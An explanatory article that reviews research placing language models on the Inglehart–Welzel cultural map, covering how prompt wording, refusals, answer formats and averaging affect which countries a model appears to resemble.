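| Model | Average distance from the 107 countries | Nearest country | Distance from Jordan, the furthest country |
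|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | Sweden, 0.24 | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | Australia, 0.86 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | Netherlands, 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | Finland, 0.20 | 4.10 |

GPT-3 had an average distance of 2.39, but from one wording only, because OpenAI withdrew it before the team could test the others.

After Jordan, the countries furthest from GPT-4o are Libya, at a distance of 4.00, and Ghana, at 3.95. Jordan is also furthest from GPT-4, followed by Moldova at 4.17, so the most distant countries are not all African or Middle Eastern. The nearest countries are mostly Protestant European or English-speaking, but the United States is not among the three nearest to any model in the table.

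GPT's default answers on these ten items are not best described as American. The map's axes partly measure religiosity and patriotism, and Americans are more religious and more patriotic than people in most other rich countries. A model that gives strongly self-expressive and fairly secular answers will therefore land closer to Finns than to Americans, even if it learned mostly from American text.

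GPT-4o is 2.40 units from Taiwan, almost exactly its average distance from all countries. Taiwan is rich, and the map places it among the Confucian societies, the most secular group. Neither wealth nor secular values are therefore enough to bring a population close to GPT-4o. The remaining difference is probably on the horizontal axis, in trust, tolerance and political participation.

Average distances should be read with caution, because any point near the edge of the map is far from most others. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average distance from the countries on the map is 3.35, but Sweden's is about as large. The model is only 0.24 from Sweden, so Sweden's own average must be between 3.1 and 3.6.

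Tao and colleagues found that all five models lean toward self-expression to a very similar degree. The models vary more on the traditional–secular axis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4 Turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. There was no trend from older to newer models.

GPT-4o is 0.45 units from Switzerland and GPT-4 Turbo is 0.28, so the two models are at most 0.73 units apart. Jordan is more than four units from both. The two models therefore resemble similar countries, even if one calls GPT-4o secular and GPT-4 Turbo traditional.

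These positions come from default answers. Naming a country in the prompt moved the models closer to that country's position in most cases. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, a replication with twelve models, placed GPT-4o's default position at 3.66 on the horizontal axis and 0.18 on the vertical, near the average it reports for Tao and colleagues' GPT models (3.35, 0.50). This agreement is only rough evidence, because the replication standardized averages from 88 countries instead of individual answers.

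### Twenty-five models in 2026

On June 25, 2026, The Economist published a larger test under the headline "AI models' values are very different from most people's". The magazine asked 25 models WVS questions and plotted them on the same two axes. The set included American models, Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and at least one model from Mistral in France.

All but one of the models tested landed in the self-expression half of the map, according to Il Post's Italian-language report *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, both lightweight models built for speed and low cost, scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. No model landed near the countries of Latin America or Africa.

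Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech report, adds that the models answered in English. It reports that a DeepSeek model was the most secular and that the popular GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country in the survey. Tao and colleagues had found GPT-3 and GPT-4 close to the world average on the traditional–secular axis. Newer GPT models may be more secular, but the two tests may also have used different prompts or calculated the coordinates differently.

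The models again differed more on religion and authority than on self-expression. Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, an investor's commentary that reproduces the magazine's chart, points out that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the vertical axis. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, however, are almost in the same place. A model's developer and country of origin are therefore poor predictors of how secular its answers will be. The lean toward self-expression is much more consistent and now appears in models from American, Chinese and French companies.

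Neither Il Post nor Newstream reports the exact prompts, the number of repetitions or the treatment of refusals. A single answer can move a model by more than one map unit, so it matters more that 24 out of 25 models fell on the same side than that two passed Sweden.

### Talkie, a model of old books

The exception is Talkie, a language model trained on English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) lists its makers as Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's first GPT models. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

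Il Post describes Talkie's answers as more conservative and less secular than those of the other models. They were still less traditional than those of people in Latin American or African countries today. Books and newspapers come from a small and unusually educated part of the population, so Talkie's answers don't show that English speakers in 1930 were less traditional than Ghanaians are today.

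Talkie's answer to the item on homosexuality could account for much of its position on the horizontal axis. English writers before 1931 mostly condemned homosexuality when they mentioned it at all. In the worked example, changing only that answer from 8 to 1 would move the model 1.2 units toward the survival end.

Talkie's answers may not come purely from old text. According to the developers' page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the chat version learned to follow instructions from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias of the period. Another language model then judged its replies during further training. If the judge was a modern model, it may have passed on some modern attitudes.

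The developers also trained a modern base model with the same architecture and amount of computation. Comparing its position on the map with that of Talkie's base model would show how much of the difference comes from the age of the training text. Il Post mentions no such comparison, and without one, Talkie's small size and unusual chat training remain possible explanations.

### Why the map and the American scale can rank countries differently

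Distance on the map and cultural distance from the United States treat the same survey answers differently, and a country can be close by one measure and far by the other. Both can look like measures of how Western a population is. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, a review of samples in organizational research, uses CFST distance from the United States as an indicator of how WEIRD a country is.

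The map and CFST differ most obviously in their choice of items. Several of the map's ten items are about religion or sexual morality, and countries disagree about these more than about most other subjects. A large gap on religion therefore has a much greater effect on the map than on CFST, which averages over many more items.

Differences between countries can also cancel out on the map. Suppose people in one country trust strangers more than people in another but are less accepting of homosexuality. The first difference moves the country right on the horizontal axis and the second moves it left, so the two countries may end up at the same point on it. CFST has no direction, so both differences add to the distance.

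Another difference is that the map compares averages, while CFST compares answer distributions. For example, respondents rate greater respect for authority as 1 (a good thing), 2 ("don't mind") or 3 (a bad thing). If everyone in one country answers 2, and in another half the people answer 1 and half answer 3, both averages are 2 and the item puts no distance between the countries on the map.

For CFST, two people from the first country never disagree, and two people from the second disagree half the time, so the average chance of disagreement within a country is 0.25. In the pooled population, half the answers are 2, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 3, so the chance of disagreement is 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.625. CFST is therefore (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.625 = 0.6, which shows that countries at the same point on the map can be very far apart by this measure.

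A country can also move on the map without its CFST changing, if people come to hold the same opinion more strongly. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged similar answers before calculating CFST, but the map uses all ten points of the scale on homosexuality. In the worked example, a country would move about half a unit to the right if everyone in it went from 7 to 10. Its CFST would stay the same if both answers fell into the merged category for "justifiable". This may partly explain why Sweden is at the edge of the map but only 0.115 from the United States on the American scale.

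Which countries appear closest to GPT depends partly on the method. In Atari and colleagues' cluster analysis, Uruguay was closer to GPT than Andorra was, but on the map, GPT-4o is about 1.57 units from Uruguay and 0.21 from Andorra. The two studies used different GPT models, which could explain some of the reversal, but Uruguay probably also resembles GPT on many subjects that the map leaves out.

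Tao and colleagues did not compare their map distances with countries' cultural distance from the United States, but their supplementary data could be used to do so. The data list each model's distance from all 107 countries, including Sweden and Norway, which Atari and colleagues' comparison lacked. Correlating the two measures would test whether a model as recent as GPT-4o is further from countries that are culturally further from the United States, though only on ten survey items.

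## How far does a model's position move when the wording changes?

For *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues gave four GPT models ten wordings of the same prompt and published each model's average position. They saw no systematic pattern in the effect of particular wordings, but the averages don't show how far apart the ten positions were. Asking which country is nearest to a model makes sense if its positions lay within a tenth of a map unit of one another, but not if they lay two units apart.

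An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad measured the scatter in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, which also tested more models.

### Thirty prompts and ten seeds

Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models the map's ten questions. Three were commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and nine were small open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the small models come from Chinese developers, and one, AceGPT-7B, is meant for Arabic speakers.

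They varied only the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the question and gives the model its role. They made 30 prompts by putting each of the ten respondent descriptions from the GPT study into three tones. The standard tone is the one that study used. The friendly tone adds phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective". They call the third tone combative, but it is only blunt, telling the model to answer "directly and decisively".

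A separate test repeated each question ten times with the same prompt but different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random draws when a model samples words, so this test shows how much the answers vary by chance alone.

They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and item:

ratio = (spread over seeds + spread over wordings) / spread between models

The ratio adds a model's spread across seeds to its spread across wordings, then divides by the spread between the twelve models' average answers. Each spread is a standard deviation. On abortion, GPT-4o's answers had a spread of 1.03 across seeds and 0.98 across wordings, and the spread between models was 1.46, so the ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46, or 1.38. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish that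 model from the average one.

Of the 117 model–item pairs with enough answers, 49 had a ratio above 1 and 14 had a ratio above 2. The median was 0.87. These are the results by model, with positions under the standard tone:

| Model | Position (horizontal, vertical) | Median ratio | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05, −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81, 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
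| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38, −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28, 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66, −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00, −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88, 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66, 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72, 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28, 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

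Of the 49 high ratios, 9 come from the commercial models' 30 pairs and 40 from the small models' 87. Small models are noisier on the whole, but GPT-4o is noisier than GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same company and answered the same prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may phrase its answers in more ways, which their software counts as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

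A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate. GPT-4o-mini's answers hardly ever change, yet its position is about three units from GPT-4o's and much further toward self-expression. A low ratio means only that another run would probably put the model in the same place.

### What changes when the tone changes

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, the largest shift in the study, and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the blunt tone moved models toward self-expression and secular values. The largest average vertical shift was 0.51 units, under the blunt tone. Each position is already an average over ten wordings, so averaging over more wordings in the same tone wouldn't remove the shift.

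Mistral-7B gave usable answers to the items on God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts. Part of its shift may come from differences in which prompts got an answer.

The tones may also change what kind of answer the prompt calls for. "You are an average human being" calls for a typical answer, while a request for "your true answer" suggests a personal one, even though both prompts give the model the same role. A model that responds to them differently isn't necessarily erratic.

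Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on homosexuality could be an example. The reference answer is the one it gave as "an average human being" in the standard tone. It chose a different number for 25 of the other 29 prompts, though this count includes changes of a single point. The spread over all 30 answers was 1.23 points on the ten-point scale, and the ratio was only 0.57.

(The text of the study calls the reference answer "modal", meaning Claude's most common one, but that can't be right. Only five of the 30 answers matched it. If no other number had come up more than five times, the answers would have covered at least six numbers, with a spread of at least 1.7.)

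Claude may have given a rather different answer for the average human being than for most of the other descriptions. People around the world are on average less accepting of homosexuality than a "world citizen", one of the other descriptions, might be. GPT-4o chose 10, the most accepting answer, under all 30 prompts.

### Refusals as missing data

Two models have no position on the map because the calculation needs answers to all ten items and each model refused at least one. Llama3.1-8B refused the items on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B refused the item on national pride under all 30.

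The refusals that Nguyen and Ahmad call categorical depend partly on the random sampling of words. In the test with different seeds, AceGPT-7B answered the pride item five times out of ten, and Llama3.1-8B answered the homosexuality item three times. Only Llama's refusal on abortion held in every run.

Recording refusals as "no variation" would make a model look perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad avoid this by leaving the ratio undefined when there are fewer than two valid answers, but two is a low minimum. AceGPT-7B answered the happiness item under only 6 of the 30 prompts. All six answers were the same, so its spread over wordings counts as zero, and this model-item pair passes with a ratio of 0.93.

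Missing answers cluster on the contested moral items that separate countries most, so they matter more than they would if they were random. In the simplified calculation used earlier to place a model on the map, changing the homosexuality answer from 1 to 10 moves the model about 1.5 units to the right. A model that refuses this item could therefore be anywhere in that range. Reporting both ends of the range would be more informative than dropping the model or filling in a middling answer.

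Refusals can also depend on who the model is portraying. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a survey about abortion as 627 invented respondents. It refused at least once in three attempts for 8 percent of the white respondents and for 75 percent of those whose race was given as "Other". Leaving out the refusals would produce a sample whiter than the one the researchers designed. Tao and colleagues' data on country prompting also lack a position for GPT-3.5 Turbo answering as a Libyan, because the model refused one of the moral items under all ten wordings.

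Human respondents also skip some of the questions that models refuse. In the European data behind *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, people most often declined to place themselves on a left-right scale or to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one model refused each of these questions completely, and the main analysis leaves both out.

Rewording an item to avoid refusals can also make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B kept refusing the original question, "How important is God in your life?" With the new wording, the item's median ratio was 1.45, the highest of the ten. With the original wording, it fell to 0.95, and abortion became the noisiest item. They conclude that paraphrasing moves unreliability from one item to another, but abortion may have ranked first only because the God item's ratio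 fell.

### Is the noise large compared with differences between countries?

The ratio compares a model's noise with the differences between models, not between countries, so it can be high even when a model's answers vary little. On the autonomy index, which runs from −2 to 2, Yi-6B's answers had a spread of 0.42 over seeds and 0.18 over wordings, but its ratio is 1.69 because the spread between models is only 0.36. If every model gave almost the same strongly Swedish answers, most ratios would be very high, even though the models would clearly be closer to Swedes than to Jordanians. The 49 high ratios therefore show that it is hard to tell models apart, not that it is hard to tell which people a model resembles.

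Adding the two spreads also probably overstates the noise. If the sources of variation are independent, their combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o on abortion, that would be √(1.03² + 0.98²), or 1.42, and the ratio would fall from 1.38 to 0.97. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum as an upper limit. With the square-root formula, the published figures give a ratio above 1 for about 37 of the 117 pairs, or 32 percent instead of 42.

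For the commercial models, the study understates the noise from sampling. Anthropic's interface offers no way to set a seed, so Claude's spread over seeds is zero on every item by construction. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. The study also reports the temperature for the wording test inconsistently, as zero in one place and as the companies' defaults in another. If the second is correct, GPT-4o's spread over wordings already includes some sampling noise, and the ratio counts it twice.

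The postmaterialism item also has a problem. GPT-4o's spread over wordings on this item is 1.14, but the standard deviation of 30 answers on an index from 1 to 3 can't exceed 1.02. The spreads may come from the numbers of the chosen options rather than the index. The two materialist goals, order and low prices, are options 1 and 3, so the distance between option numbers would mean nothing. Six of the 49 high ratios are for this item.

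Units on the two maps aren't directly comparable, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from country averages, while the GPT study used individual answers. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so each item's standard deviation is smaller. On trust, it might be 0.43 between people but only 0.15 between countries. A model that switches from "most people can be trusted" to "one must be very careful" then moves 2.3 standard deviations when measured against individual answers and 6.7 against country averages, before any weighting. Countries probably also lie further apart on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, so a shift of 2.4 units there is smaller, relative to the distances between countries, than the same shift on the GPT study's map.

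Every prompt was in English, including those for the Chinese models and AceGPT-7B, so the study can't show whether answers in other languages would be more or less stable.

### The order of the answers and the form of the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the comparison with countries that the ratio lacks. They tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's collection of Pew and WVS questions. They either reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the answer's text instead of its number.

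Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but all five models' answers shifted. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point question, a shift of 0.114 requires about a third of the answers to move one step in the same direction.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest, a property they call extrapolability. The models answered Hofstede's questionnaire as if they were typical people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by the results. Groups based on one or two of the six dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the human data. Ten items about religion, tolerance and trust may therefore be a poor guide to a model's answers, or a nation's, on other subjects.

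Their third test examined steerability, meaning whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. When models answered as people from 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A prompt optimized by software on half the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance is probably unavoidable, because a model picks one option while a country's figure is an average of many people's answers.

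The choice of options can even create a preference. GPT-4o favored some nationalities when it had to choose between saving a person from one country or from another, but it picked "no preference" every time that option was available. Khan and colleagues recommend more checks, and that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results, but they don't conclude that surveys of models are worthless.

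Nguyen and Ahmad kept the answer options in the same order throughout, so they may have missed a source of noise larger than wording. According to *QSTN* (2025), all nine models in earlier tests by Rupprecht and colleagues chose an option more often when it came last in the list. Llama-3.1-8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Larger models gave steadier answers.

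*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of paraphrasing the instruction and reordering the options in four families of models. On WVS items and other opinion questions, the most common answer made up 89 percent of answers across paraphrases, but only 33 percent across option orders. The second figure may be too low, because reordering gave just 49 percent on factual questions, where a model that can answer correctly should choose the same answer in any order. Perhaps the comparison partly tracked the letter of the chosen option instead of its content.

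A different format can also reduce the noise. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* asked newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for the percentage of people who would choose each option. It cites Liu and colleagues' finding that such percentages correlate above 0.96 between the original prompts and altered ones. One would expect them to be steadier. If a model leans 51 to 49 toward trusting people and a new wording makes it 49 to 51, its single answer flips completely, but its percentages move by two points. (A high correlation could still hide a shift that affects all the answers alike.)

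Most of these tests of wording used single answers at temperature 0, which exaggerate such flips. That setting may also bias the comparison with people. Every model Libovický tested was further from Americans under greedy decoding (temperature 0) than under sampling, for every type of prompt.

### The region and the nearest country

On the GPT study's map, GPT-4o is 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra. Even a small change in the prompt can erase a difference of 0.01, so "GPT-4o is closest to Finland" describes the result from only one set of prompts. Several other European countries are within half a unit, and a modest shift could put any of them first.

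GPT-4o would have to move much further to end up closer to Jordan than to Finland. Jordan is 4.10 units away, so that would take a shift of about two units in almost exactly the right direction. Mistral-7B's largest shift might be enough if it were on the same scale and in that direction. But on average, the friendly and blunt tones moved models further toward self-expression and secular values, away from Jordan.

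All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map under the standard tone. This result is much more reliable than any model's individual position, but less specific. The self-expression half includes several Latin American countries, so being there doesn't make a model Western. Gemma2-2B, at 0.88, is close enough to the middle that a different prompt could move it into the other half.

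The results on the vertical axis support even weaker conclusions. Six of the ten models were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. GPT-4o was 0.18 above the line and Claude 0.39, both less than the average shift from the blunt tone, so this evidence is too weak to classify either model as secular or traditional.

Rankings of models are also unstable in the middle. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models 224 short scenarios with two acceptable choices, each reflecting one end of a value dimension related to the map's axes. The models advised someone, acted for a user, chose on a person's behalf or judged what someone else had done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both dimensions in all four roles, but models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The overall share of secular or freedom-oriented choices ranged from 57 percent when the models acted for a user to 80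 percent when they judged someone else. The researchers didn't rephrase the scenarios or reverse the options, the changes that mattered most in the other studies, so we don't know whether even the top ranks would hold under them.

This kind of noise is less of a threat to the finding that GPT's resemblance to people declines with cultural distance from the United States. That finding rests on 262 variables instead of ten, so random changes in individual answers should largely cancel out. Every country is also compared with the same GPT answers, so a chance change in one answer affects the order of countries only to the extent that the countries differ on that item. But the changes would not cancel out if a wording pushed many answers in the same direction. Repeating the analysis with several tones and with the options reversed would show how much the correlation of −.70 changes.

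## What does a single point leave out?

Even if a model gave the same answers under every wording, its position on the Inglehart–Welzel map would leave out a lot. The map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, and each country's position averages the answers of people who disagree with one another. Some of the lost information could change which country a model appears to resemble.

### Compatriots disagree with one another

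Most of the variation in people's values is between people who live in the same country. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) found, in survey data from 76 countries, that ethnicity predicts people's values but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. A person's country matters more than their ethnic group, but it probably accounts for no more than about a tenth of the variation in WVS answers.

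CFST, the measure behind the American scale, shows what this means for two people chosen at random. If two countries have equal weight, half of the pairs drawn from the pooled population are compatriots. People from different countries therefore disagree more often than compatriots by a factor of

(1 + CFST) / (1 − CFST)

For the United States and Egypt, the largest distance on the American scale, this is 1.234 / 0.766, or about 1.6. For the United States and Canada it is 1.05, so an American and a Canadian disagree only about 5 percent more often than two compatriots do. (These factors are approximate, because the published distances are averages over many items.)

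Individuals are widely scattered on the map too. Component scores usually have a standard deviation of 1 across all respondents, and the map's formula multiplies the horizontal score by 1.81. Respondents' positions on that axis would then have a standard deviation of about 1.8 map units, although part of this spread comes from differences between countries. GPT-4o is 0.20 units from the Finnish average, so most Finns are probably further from the average Finn than GPT-4o is.

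Regions can also differ from one another. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated CFST between regions with at least 100 respondents in four large populations. The average distance was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union (where the regions are countries) and 0.11 in India. Two Indian regions are, on average, about as far apart as the United States and Japan. A model that matches India's average exactly may still be a poor match for any particular part of India.

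The American figure is so low that sampling noise could account for much of it. Two identical regions with 100 respondents each would have an average CFST of about 0.005 by chance alone.

Americans still disagree with one another a great deal, as their answers on divorce showed. US regions are similar because much the same disagreements exist in each. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that ethnicity, religion and social class probably divide people within countries as well, but they didn't measure those differences. Finding that a model is closest to Americans therefore doesn't show which Americans it resembles.

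### One answer compared with an average

The WVS codes the trust item as 1 for "most people can be trusted" and 2 for "one must be very careful". If 60 percent of people in a country choose the first answer, the country's average is 1.4. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 1.0. The standard deviation within the country is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so the model's score is about 0.8 standard deviations from the country's average, toward more trust, even though it matches the majority's answer.

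This can place a model beyond every country on the map. The example below uses an invented country with very self-expressive values and a model that always gives that country's most common answer. It keeps the earlier worked example's averages and standard deviations for all respondents, and higher numbers again mean more self-expression (so trust is now 1 and caution 0).

| Item | Answers in the country | Country average | Model's answer | Difference in standard deviations |
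|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1 to 4) | 40% very happy, 50% quite happy, 10% not very happy | 3.3 | 3 | −0.43 |
| Trust (0 or 1) | 60% trust most people | 0.6 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Petition (1 to 3) | 70% have signed, 20% might, 10% never would | 2.6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Homosexuality (1 to 10) | 60% choose 10, the others average 5 | 8.0 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Postmaterialism (1 to 3) | 25% highest score, 60% middle, 15% lowest | 2.1 | 2 | −0.17 |

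The difference on trust is 0.93 here because the map divides by the standard deviation of all respondents (0.43), not by the country's own. The five differences add up to 1.42. With the same weights as before, this puts the country at about 2.6 on the horizontal axis and the model at 3.4. If no country on the map were more self-expressive than this one, the model would be outside the range of all countries even though it gives the country's most common answer to every item.

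The two models that The Economist placed beyond Sweden could be examples of this. Their positions don't necessarily mean that their answers reflect more extreme values than Swedes hold, because many individual Swedes must also be further along the axis than the Swedish average. With the figures used here, a respondent who gave the most self-expressive answer to all five items would be at 5.2, but a country could be there only if everyone in it answered that way.

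The artefact can make a model look either more or less trusting than a country. Where 80 percent of people say one must be very careful in dealing with others, a model that always gives that answer looks more distrustful than the country. The problem is worse on maps like Nguyen and Ahmad's, which standardize by the variation between country averages.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* used a temperature of 0, so a model that gave "most people can be trusted" a probability of 51 percent would get the same score as one that gave it 99 percent. Averaging over ten wordings helps a little if the model's answer changes between them, but seven trusting answers out of ten would reflect the model's sensitivity to wording, which has little to do with how many people trust others.

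### What full distributions add

For a two-option item, the average already shows how many people chose each option, so comparing answer distributions solves the problem only if the model has a distribution too. A single answer from the model doesn't show how likely it was to give that answer, but researchers can estimate this from its probabilities or from repeated sampling. A model that gave trust a probability of 60 percent would exactly match the country with the average of 1.4.

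On longer scales, comparing distributions also shows differences that are lost in the averages. If half the people in a country rate homosexuality as 1 and half as 10, while a model's answers are split evenly between 5 and 6, both averages are 5.5. But the rescaled Wasserstein distance is 0.44, and nobody in the country gave either of the model's answers.

However, an answer that represents a population badly can still suit individuals fairly well. The model that always chooses trust disagrees with 40 percent of people in the country where 60 percent trust others. Two randomly chosen people from that country disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The model therefore agrees with people there slightly more often than they agree with one another, even though it looks too trusting on the map.

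Boelaert and colleagues' results suggest that models' answers often vary much less than people's. Nguyen and Ahmad's results also suggest this, since GPT-4o gave homosexuality the same rating under all 30 of their prompts. These studies used different models and methods, so they don't show how large the gap is for a typical model.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* reports that 40 percent of Qwen-3-4B's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10 when it was asked the map's questions directly. Only three of the ten items have a ten-point scale, so the figure can't be a share of all its answers on the original scales and probably refers to those three items alone. This narrowness is a tendency to give middling answers to different questions, not a lack of variation in repeated answers to the same question.

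Narrow answers are not always a fault. A chatbot that condemned divorce in one conversation and approved of it in the next would better match the spread of American opinion, but few users would want it. The narrowness matters most when researchers use a model in place of survey respondents or treat its one answer as a national average.

### Different moral judgments at the same point

A model's coordinates don't show its answers to particular questions, because differences on two items can cancel out. The following profiles are invented. The calculation is again simplified, with five equally weighted items on each axis, and assumes a standard deviation of 3 for both abortion and the importance of God. The six items not shown have the same middling answers in both profiles.

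| Item | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most people can be trusted | One must be very careful |
| Homosexuality (10 = always justifiable) | 2 | 10 |
| Importance of God (10 = very important) | 3 | 10 |
| Abortion (10 = always justifiable) | 2 | 9 |
| Horizontal coordinate | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Vertical coordinate | Same as B | Same as A |

Profile A combines trust in strangers and little concern for God with condemnation of homosexuality and abortion. Profile B is the opposite on all four. The difference in trust almost exactly offsets the eight-point difference on homosexuality on the horizontal axis, and the seven-point differences on God and abortion offset each other on the vertical axis. Two models with these profiles would therefore appear at almost the same point on the map but give users opposite answers about abortion.

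The real weights are not equal, so the exact numbers would change, but the problem would remain. The ten items and indexes allow about 4.3 million combinations of answers. In a grid of squares 0.1 units wide covering all possible positions, each square would contain hundreds of combinations on average.

Such odd profiles should be rare among country averages. The map groups these items because people's answers to them tend to correlate, and countries that accept homosexuality also tend to have more trusting populations. But the two axes capture only 39 percent of the variation between individuals, and models don't have to combine opinions the way people do. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, for example, are in almost the same place on The Economist's chart but could still disagree about abortion. Publishing each model's ten answers next to its coordinates would show whether they do, and would take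 almost no effort.

### Dilemmas instead of survey questions

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* cites some evidence that people's WVS answers are linked to their real behavior, but cautions against assuming the same of models, which may arrive at their answers in a completely different way.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, replaced the map's questions with everyday dilemmas. In one, a company may swap religious holidays for elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600 of them, set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. They used half to develop their methods and half for testing.

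The three models tested were small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each dilemma had two options, A and B, representing opposite ends of a value. The researchers calculated what share of the combined probability the model gave to the two letters went to the secular or self-expressive option. They then averaged these shares and converted them to the original survey scales to place the model on the map.

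With direct questions, the models were already toward the secular, self-expressive corner. With dilemmas, all three moved further into it. These are their default distances from four countries when they responded to dilemmas:

| Model | Denmark | Vietnam | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.71 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.65 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.59 | 3.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.14 | 3.05 | 3.66 | 3.90 |

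Every model is closest to Denmark, which fits the pattern in the larger models' direct answers. Vietnam comes next, then India, then Mexico. This is the reverse of their order on the American scale, where Mexico is closest to the United States (0.077), followed by India (0.093) and Vietnam (0.182). Three countries are too few to prove much, but distance from the United States clearly doesn't predict these results. Mexicans' religiosity probably explains more of their distance from the models on the map.

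The researchers see dilemmas as a way around the evasive answers that models often give to direct questions. Llama, for instance, refused 10 percent of direct questions when told only which country it came from, and 30 percent when the prompt described a typical person there in detail. On this view, refusals and neutral answers partly determine the models' positions under direct questioning, and the dilemmas come closer to their actual preferences.

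But the format alone could have produced the shift. A person who rates homosexuality as 6 out of 10 is mildly accepting, and might well choose the tolerant option in nearly every dilemma. If they chose it 95 percent of the time, converting that to the ten-point scale would give 9.6. A forced choice has no middle option, so it can turn a weak but consistent leaning into an extreme score. The study compares the models' positions with those of people who answered ordinary survey questions. It would be fairer to use people who had responded to the same dilemmas.

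The researchers gave 65 Vietnamese people some of the dilemmas and all ten survey questions to check whether people's survey answers predicted their choices. For six of the ten items, the relationship was statistically significant in at least one of two tests, but only five of those worked as intended. The sixth was trust, where the correlation was −0.30, so people who said they trusted others tended to choose the less trusting option.

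Four of those five are on the vertical axis: God, authority, autonomy and abortion. On the horizontal axis, only homosexuality worked as intended. The happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, and the postmaterialism dilemmas were about personal choices, whereas the survey's questions on it are about national goals. The models' shift toward secular values is therefore easier to interpret than their shift toward self-expression, which may partly reflect something the survey doesn't measure.

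Even the secular shift could depend on how the dilemmas were written. Two human raters and a language model checked the test set, and 296 of the 300 dilemmas passed by majority vote. Most of the failures concerned religion, where at least one rater thought the options weren't neutral. If the secular option sounded more reasonable, a model could choose it without being especially secular.

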